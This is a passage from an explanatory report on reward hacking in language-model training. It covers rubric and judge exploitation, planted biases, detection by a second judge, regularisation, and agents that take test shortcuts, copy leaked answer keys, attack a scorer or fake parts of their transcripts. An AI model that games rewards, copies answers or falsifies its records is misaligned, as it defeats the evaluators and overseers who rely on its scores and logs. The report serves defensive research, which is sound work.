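where K is the KL distance allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is the smaller term, the policy could safely move further. If the data term is smaller, moving further can't help and may do harm. The allowed distance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Each tenfold increase in comparisons justifies about 2.3 more units of KL distance, but going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about 12% if the gain is proportional to √log M.

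The researchers tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no noise, a curve based on √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold scores. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but curves proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. The study extends the 2022 curves rather than correcting them. It used no human preferences and reweighted stored answers instead of training a policy.

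### Two ways to exploit a rubric

Rubrics are more specific than a reward model's single score, but a policy can still exploit them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using rewards from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but never supplied the reward.

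Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training (%) | Exploitation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9 | Rose from 39 to 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8 | Rose from 63 to 75 |
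| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1 | 15 to 21, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the policy was mostly learning to score well with GPT-4o-mini. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving.

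The judges' mistakes fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit for only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. For the retailer, a judge might credit "gives the return limit for opened audio goods" when the answer only discusses returns. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many of these errors, in almost the same proportions.

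The policy can also exploit the rubric, even when the judge applies it correctly. After training with the strong judge in medicine, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

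A likely reason is that 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% went to criteria for avoiding faults or verifying that a claim was true. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. To do so, they would have to train again with different weights. They also ran each combination of judge and subject only once.

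### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, a judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows exactly when the policy starts to exploit one. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a single known bias to the reward. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against a rubric, and another checked for a chosen habit, such as self-praise. The reward was the rubric score, plus 0.5 if the habit was present. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B once for each combination of four habits and two tasks, and it exploited the bias in six of the eight runs.

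They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It compares the odds of the habit in good answers with its odds in the rest, so a value below 1 means the habit was less common in good answers.

| Task | Habit that earned the bonus | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
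| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Following instructions | A particular format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Health advice | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health advice | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Health advice | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health advice | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |

The original model scored 31.7 on the first benchmark and 42.8 on the second. Every bias therefore made the policy learn less than it otherwise would have, and four of the six left it worse than before training.

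Hacking tended to start earlier with habits that correlated with good answers, presumably because training on real quality also made those habits more common. Hacking through self-praise started late, so a run that looks healthy at step 400 may fail at step 480. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, and the bonus was more regular than most natural biases. The policy also never exploited the blessings when following instructions or the format when giving health advice.

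### Predicting which loophole comes first

A policy can exploit a judge's mistake only if it sometimes produces the kind of answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a number they call exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share that have the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose the retailer trains on 256 answers per step. If 4% of them contain a misleading quotation and the judge accepts 30% of those, the exposure is 3.1 false rewards per step. If 0.3% have strange formatting and the judge accepts 90% of those, the exposure is 0.7. The policy will probably learn to use misleading quotations first because they earn more false rewards per step, even though the judge accepts a larger share of the strangely formatted answers.

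Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven judges. They chose 14 patterns that judges were known to accept wrongly, such as bare claims that the answer is correct. The original policy used these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and no run without planted patterns led to hacking within 300 steps. They therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on examples that contained each one at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%.

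The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. Selecting by the judge's false acceptance rate alone would have identified that pattern in six runs, and selecting by the policy's habits alone would have identified it in two. In six further runs with only two planted patterns, the predictions recorded before training were all correct.

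Hacking occurred only on hard problems, which the policy had originally solved about 17% of the time. When most answers in a group fail, GRPO gives a falsely accepted answer an advantage about 2.6 times as large as on the easy problems. The retailer's risk is therefore greatest on questions its agent usually gets wrong.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. On the hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) in all three runs, but exploited one with 93.3% in only one of three. The more accurate judge was better on ordinary answers but accepted the planted patterns more often. When the researchers rejected the winning pattern by rule in two of the runs, the policy began exploiting another one only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

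Exposure predicts only the first loophole. A pattern that the judge accepts more often can take over later, as happened in several runs. The study covers one small policy and patterns that the researchers planted, often in large amounts, so it doesn't show how often hacking would arise naturally. It also used patterns known from earlier work, whereas the retailer would first have to find its own by reading wrong answers that its judge accepted. An agent with tools may also have loopholes outside its text if it can act on the test itself.

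### Checking with a second judge

The retailer can't see true quality during training, but it can watch for growing disagreement between judges. In the two-judge protocol of Yang and colleagues, who developed rubric dropout, GPT-4o-mini is the cheap judge that supplies the reward. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another company, provides occasional checks. Both grade the policy's answers to questions from a different benchmark.

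With an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the scores from GPT-4o-mini and the stronger judge both rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. The stronger judge's score then fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%, and the gap between them widened from 29 points to as much as 44. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak. By then the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

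Yang and colleagues look for the two curves moving in opposite directions as a sign of hacking. The gap alone isn't enough evidence, because one judge may be stricter, and a constant difference in strictness would shift one curve up or down without changing its shape.

Even the stronger judge can mislead, because it isn't ground truth. Its errors may change with the policy's style, which would bend its score curve even if quality stayed the same. Errors that both judges share are a more serious problem, since the policy can exploit them while both scores rise. Both judges also use the same rubric, so comparing their scores can't reveal what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that problem only by asking their panel to judge without the rubric. OpenAI's A/B tests before the GPT-4o update had a similar gap.

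The retailer's warehouse records are a better check, but they cover only some questions and arrive late, so a second judge is still useful. If the retailer also uses that judge's scores to choose which version to release, it needs a different test for the final evaluation. The same is true if it uses staff checks to help set the weights.

### The KL penalty and gradient regularisation

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. At any distance from the original policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. The penalty takes little compute, but it limits good changes as well as bad ones.

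Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularisation, which restrains the policy in a different way. They argue that false rewards often sit on narrow peaks. A judge may overrate one odd arrangement of brackets but give similar answers a low score. On such a peak, small changes to the policy's parameters change the reward sharply. The method therefore maximises

average reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

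where the gradient measures how steeply the reward changes with the parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the second term, the trainer moves the parameters slightly along the gradient, calculates the gradient again and compares the two.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models. AlpacaFarm measures how often GPT-4.1-nano picks the model's answer over a reference answer, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

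| Test and model size | Source of the reward | Before training (%) | No restraint (%) | KL penalty (%) | Gradient regularisation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5 billion | Reward model | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, 3 billion | Reward model | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, 0.5 billion | Rules | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | Rules | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
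| GSM8K, 0.5 billion | Judge | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | Judge | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Without any regularisation, the larger model trained with a judge almost stopped solving problems, even though the judge was given the correct answers. A KL penalty prevented this collapse, but it made the smaller model do eight points worse when the reward came from rules. Gradient regularisation did best in every comparison. With it, training with a weaker judge gave the same accuracy as training with a stronger judge without regularisation.

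The extra computation adds little time to training. In one set of runs, the update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so each step took only about 1% longer. Developers also have to tune the penalty's strength, as the researchers did for every method on AlpacaFarm.

Gradient regularisation may not help when the false peak is broad. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could even steer the policy towards such a peak, although they didn't observe this in their experiments. The retailer's customers will probably like "You have 30 days" in almost any wording, so a reward model trained on their ratings may have a broad false peak.

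### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric dropout makes a rubric harder to exploit by randomly removing a fraction of its criteria at each step, always keeping at least three. The reward is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that the response meets. With the retailer's four-criterion rubric, at most one criterion could be removed per step. An agent that relied on a cheerful greeting would earn nothing for it whenever that criterion was removed. All rollouts for the same question lose the same criteria so that their rewards are comparable.

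The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak (%) | Medicine, average of steps 400–600 (%) | Science, peak (%) | Science, average of steps 400–600 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline and barely changed the peaks. The science run without dropout was still ten points better at its peak than the dropout runs were late in training. A developer who can run a second judge would gain more by stopping training at the right time. Dropout is more useful when the right time is unknown, and it needs no extra calls to the judge. The gains were less consistent for smaller models, and dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine gave a worse result than dropping none.

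Random dropout works less well when criteria overlap. If three criteria all reward a friendly tone and each has a 50% chance of removal, the chance that all three are removed is only 12.5%. Block dropout, a variant that removes similar criteria together, improved the stronger judge's score further in both subjects and at every model size.

Yang and colleagues also tried a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the rollouts differ most. In medicine, its late average was 27.0%, below the 28.2% for ordinary training. They suspect the method concentrates the reward on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit. SAW, which weights whole signals by their spread, might carry a similar risk, though this experiment didn't test it.

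### Better judges and fresh rubrics

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B reduced false credits. It also cut the loss in overall quality, judged without a rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The trained model was still worse than the original by this measure, and GPT-OSS-120B is substantially more expensive to run.

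Using several judges as the reward should help when their mistakes differ, but it multiplies the scoring work and doesn't correct the mistakes they share. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining several reward models reduced over-optimisation. Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel only to check the results, so its success doesn't show how well it would work as a reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide, without a second judge, when to stop training. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The check requires 3,000 sampled answers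 each time, but no outside model. Since it tracks the panel's rubric score, it can't detect faults that the rubric omits.

Another approach is to update the scorer as the policy changes. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. Every round also requires new labels. Rubrics could be updated similarly, by reading the policy's latest answers and adding criteria for new faults. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this as a next step but did not test how it would affect the hacking they measured.

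### Better evaluators or stronger optimisation

On an optimistic reading of these results, reward hacking comes from weak evaluators and will shrink as they improve. The strong judge's exploitation rate stayed low and did not rise, and the policy it trained kept improving on HealthBench. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, one judge almost never accepted the planted patterns, and no policy exploited that judge. In Gao and colleagues' study, larger and better-trained reward models also raised the gold scores.

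The pessimistic reading is that stronger optimisation will exploit whatever errors remain. Even with the strong judge, the panel rejected at least 15% of new credits. Blocking one loophole led the policy to another almost at once, and Aouad and colleagues' bound implies that each additional human comparison adds less protection than the last.

The best-of-n example shows how both can be true. If a better judge or a better policy made the misleading quotation ten times rarer, 0.2% instead of 2%, picking the best of 64 answers would be right 88% of the time instead of 27%. An improvement like this allows more optimisation, but enough optimisation can still cancel the gain. Picking the best of 1,000 answers would be right only 14% of the time.

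It is less clear how quickly that happens in practice. Larger policies did not over-optimise sooner in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and Mahmoud and colleagues saw much the same exploitation at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The policy also did not find two of the eight planted biases. These results are evidence against the idea that a more capable model always finds more errors, but all the policies were small by current standards, and most of the recent runs lasted only a few hundred steps.

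The optimistic reading is therefore better supported for mistakes in applying a rubric than for faults in the rubric itself. A stronger judge can notice when an answer omits the limit for opened audio goods. But if the retailer's rubric never penalises false promises about repairs, a stronger judge will apply that incomplete rubric more accurately, and an agent that makes such promises can still earn a full score.

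## Shortcuts that agents take when they can act on the test

A model that only writes text can exploit a scorer only through its wording, but an agent with tools can also act on the test itself. Suppose the retailer rewards its support agent whenever the order database shows a return for the right item. If the agent can write to that database, it can register the return without checking whether the customer is entitled to one. If it can open the folder of test questions, it can read the expected answers, and if it can edit the scoring program, it can give itself a high score without doing the task.

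NIST, the US standards institute, found such shortcuts in the logs of its own evaluations and sorts them into two categories. In solution contamination, the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough of a security exercise. In grader gaming, the model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring, for example by writing code to suit the tests. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish the two by whether the agent has changed what it knows about the answer or how the scorer treats a given answer. The difference matters in practice because evaluators have to hide the answers to address the first problem and repair the scorer to address the second.

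### Optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents take a shortcut that they could ignore. Each task gives the agent a table of data and asks for a program that predicts one column from the others. The agent tries to get the best score on a public test set, using an evaluator that it can't change. The researchers also score the final program on a hidden test set that lacks the shortcut.

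In the first of three tasks, the training data and the public test share entities, such as customers. A program that predicts spending can then look up what each customer spent before, which doesn't help with new customers. In the second, the training data contains near-copies of the test rows with the same targets. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so no program can reliably beat 50% unless it fits the particular labels in the public test.

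Seven agents each had 180 runs, half of them with an added rule that warned against such shortcuts. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, read the agent's actions, its final program and its scores on both test sets, and decided whether the program amounted to reward hacking. They agreed on 93.6% of the runs. The table gives the share they classed as reward hacking:

| Agent | All runs (%) | Runs with a logged experiment (%) | Without the rule (%) | With the rule (%) |
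|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1 | 76.5 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3 | 69.6 | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 67.1 | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3 | 55.3 | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8 | 46.8 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| Overall | 57.1 | 63.3 | 60.2 | 54.0 |

Kimi's low shortcut rate of 20.8% is misleading because the agent logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. The rate corresponds to about 37 runs, which is 46.8% of the 79 runs in which Kimi did log an experiment. An agent that barely attempts a task has little chance to cheat at it, so a developer should compare cheating rates only among agents that do the work.

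The rule lowered the overall rate by 6.2 points, and most of that came from GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by 8.9 points, and four other agents showed no significant change. DeepSeek got worse by 8.3 points, although the uncertainty ranges of its two figures overlap.

Without the rule, it is debatable whether the first shortcut is cheating. A human analyst who saw the same customers in both tables might well use their past spending, and the researchers had asked only for the best public score. The judges also counted programs that did much worse on the hidden test because of ordinary optimisation rather than a deliberate exploit. The 54% with the rule is better evidence of cheating, since the rule mentioned overlapping entities and duplicates. Another judge checked whether the agents had shown signs of recognising the shortcuts. In the runs that both original judges had flagged, six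 of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned the method at least 88% of the time.

The results also varied by task, from 82.5% for overlapping entities and 72.5% for near-copies to 16.3% for the coin flips. The coin-flip figure omits a lot of rule-breaking. Agents often used the test labels to compare candidate programs, which their instructions forbade, but the judges didn't count this if the final program scored near chance on the hidden test.

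These rates depend on the shortcut being readily available. Before they built BaitBench, Prasad and colleagues ran agents on an open-source project for improving the training of a small language model. They saw no clear cheating, even when they told the agents that funding depended on the results or set impossible targets. BaitBench therefore doesn't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Prasad and colleagues also didn't train the agents on its tasks, so the results show what agents do before training rewards such shortcuts. If the retailer rewarded a public score that such a shortcut raises, and the policy already took the shortcut in half its rollouts, training would have many examples of it to reinforce.

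### When a search agent finds the answer key

Search agents can look up the answers to a test, because developers often test them on public benchmarks whose questions and answers are online. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three agents from the search company Perplexity. For about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult expert questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. One agent had calculated a different answer but replaced it with the one in the copy.

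When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the loss across all of Humanity's Last Exam would be half a point, which fits the modest overall drop they observed. But blocking one site doesn't stop all leaks. Scores on two of the three benchmarks were also lower when the agents could search only pages from before the benchmark's release, so later pages on other sites may have contained answers. But some of those pages may just have been useful sources.

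Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, used six sets of medical questions to look for leaks across the web. Their main agent, Tongyi Deep Research, opened a page containing both the question and its answer for about 1% of the questions in the least affected set and 24% in the most affected, MedMCQA, which comes from medical entrance exams. On another exam set, MedQA, the agent's current answer was right 7.7% of the time just before it found the leaked answer and 89.7% just after. This contrast is exaggerated, because the researchers counted the agent as wrong whenever it hadn't answered yet.

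The effect on the total score was much smaller. Without the MedMCQA questions with leaked answers, the agent's accuracy falls from 87.3% to about 85%. Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the gap between the agent's accuracy on all the questions (24.8%) and on those for which its searches turned up no suspicious links (20.8%). But the questions without suspicious links may have been harder. The detector also found a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two points.

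A high rate of leaks doesn't necessarily inflate the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but scored 99% with web search and 97% without. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a correction to the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. An improved check found 11 unintended solutions in the version that used several agents. When Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran those problems, the agents still solved eight, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

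### Why a reward teaches the agent to look up the answer

A leaked answer distorts one score in an evaluation, but in training it also changes the agent. An outcome reward is the same whether the agent copied the answer from the benchmark or worked it out from its sources. As with the faulty judges that Lyu and colleagues studied, the effect is strongest on hard questions. If one of eight rollouts finds a page with the question and answer and the other seven fail, GRPO gives the successful rollout an advantage of 2.65. That advantage falls to 0.38 if six of the others answer correctly by ordinary research. The agent may even learn to paste the question's wording into its queries to find a copy of it.

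Some rewards for better searching would add to the problem. A reward for retrieving any document that contains the reference answer gives full credit for finding the answer key. A judge that checks answers against the retrieved text will rate a copied answer as well supported. A penalty for each search may favour copying, since finding the key can take fewer searches than doing the research. Credit for finding particular passages is safer, because the answer key isn't one of them. None of these studies trained a policy on leaked questions, so they don't show how quickly it would learn to copy the answers.

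The retailer could create this problem without using a public benchmark. Its training questions come from past conversations. If the search index includes the archive of resolved cases, the agent can find the conversation it is supposed to answer, along with the reply from staff. The agent's reward would rise, but this shortcut would not help it answer new questions, which have no reply in the archive. The retailer should remove the training conversations from the index, along with any later notes that quote them.

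### An attack aimed at the scorer

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR did not investigate earlier incidents during training. The attack happened in an evaluation, so it doesn't show which reward, if any, caused the behaviour.

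### What developers can do

The first precaution is to run the scorer where the agent can't reach it. This wasn't enough in BaitBench, where the agents couldn't change the evaluator but exploited the data instead. The hidden test set revealed the exploits. On the two tasks that required predicting a number, the median increase in error from the public to the hidden test was 1.005 for the programs that the judges flagged and 0.012 for the others. The judges had seen these scores, so the gap isn't independent proof that they were right. The retailer's agent needs write access to the order database, so a program that checks for a return record should also check the purchase date and the returns policy in files that the agent can't edit.

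Blocking sources stops leaks only from the sites on the list. A restricted search engine can help, but only if its sources don't include the test material. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no detected leaks on 100 MedQA questions but had a leakage rate of 78% on a benchmark made from PubMed articles. Filtering by date isn't reliable either. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) recommends stronger safeguards or a frozen copy of the web with a date on each page. A frozen copy also gives every rollout the same evidence, but it can't test whether an agent finds recent information.

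Keeping test questions private prevents only one of the five leaks that Angulo and colleagues list, which is the question itself appearing in the training data. The training data may also contain the document behind the question, the later outcome that settles it, or many questions of the same type, and the agent may find the answer during the test. Fresh questions prevent more of these leaks because they can cover events after training. They also deal with memorised answers, which blocking websites can't do. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that one model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions without searching. The retailer gets fresh questions from its customers every day, but someone has to work out the right answers.

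Explicit rules take almost no effort to add, but their effect is hard to predict. The results in BaitBench were mixed. Prasad and colleagues also ran a few tests on PostTrainBench, which gives an agent a few hours to improve a small language model. The agent cheated in none of the four runs with the original rules, but in four of the five runs after the researchers removed the rules against specific tricks, such as training on the test questions. The runs had different time limits, and there were too few to give a reliable rate of cheating.

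Small trials can also mislead. In another early test, asking agents to log their experiments seemed to stop the cheating, which fell from two runs in three to none in three. But agents in BaitBench, which already required a log, still cheated in 35 of 63 runs. Asking them to judge the validity of each experiment as well made no difference, and they cheated in 40 of 71 runs. Angulo and colleagues reject instructions as a safeguard altogether, because an evaluation shouldn't rely on the obedience of the system it is testing.

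Reviewing whole rollouts can catch shortcuts that the final answer doesn't reveal. NIST has too many transcripts for people to read, so it uses language models to check them against a list of known kinds of cheating, with a category for anything else. Such reviewers miss some cases. On one of the medical sets, Wang and colleagues' detector found 83% of the leaked answers that people had identified, with no false alarms. The retailer could give a flagged rollout a reward of zero, but the policy might then learn shortcuts that the reviewer doesn't recognise.

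An agent that can change its own transcript may also fake parts of it. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that agents had successfully faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents looked for ways to do this because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers. The retailer should therefore review the logs of its search engine and order database as well as the agent's own transcript, and store them where the agent can't change them.
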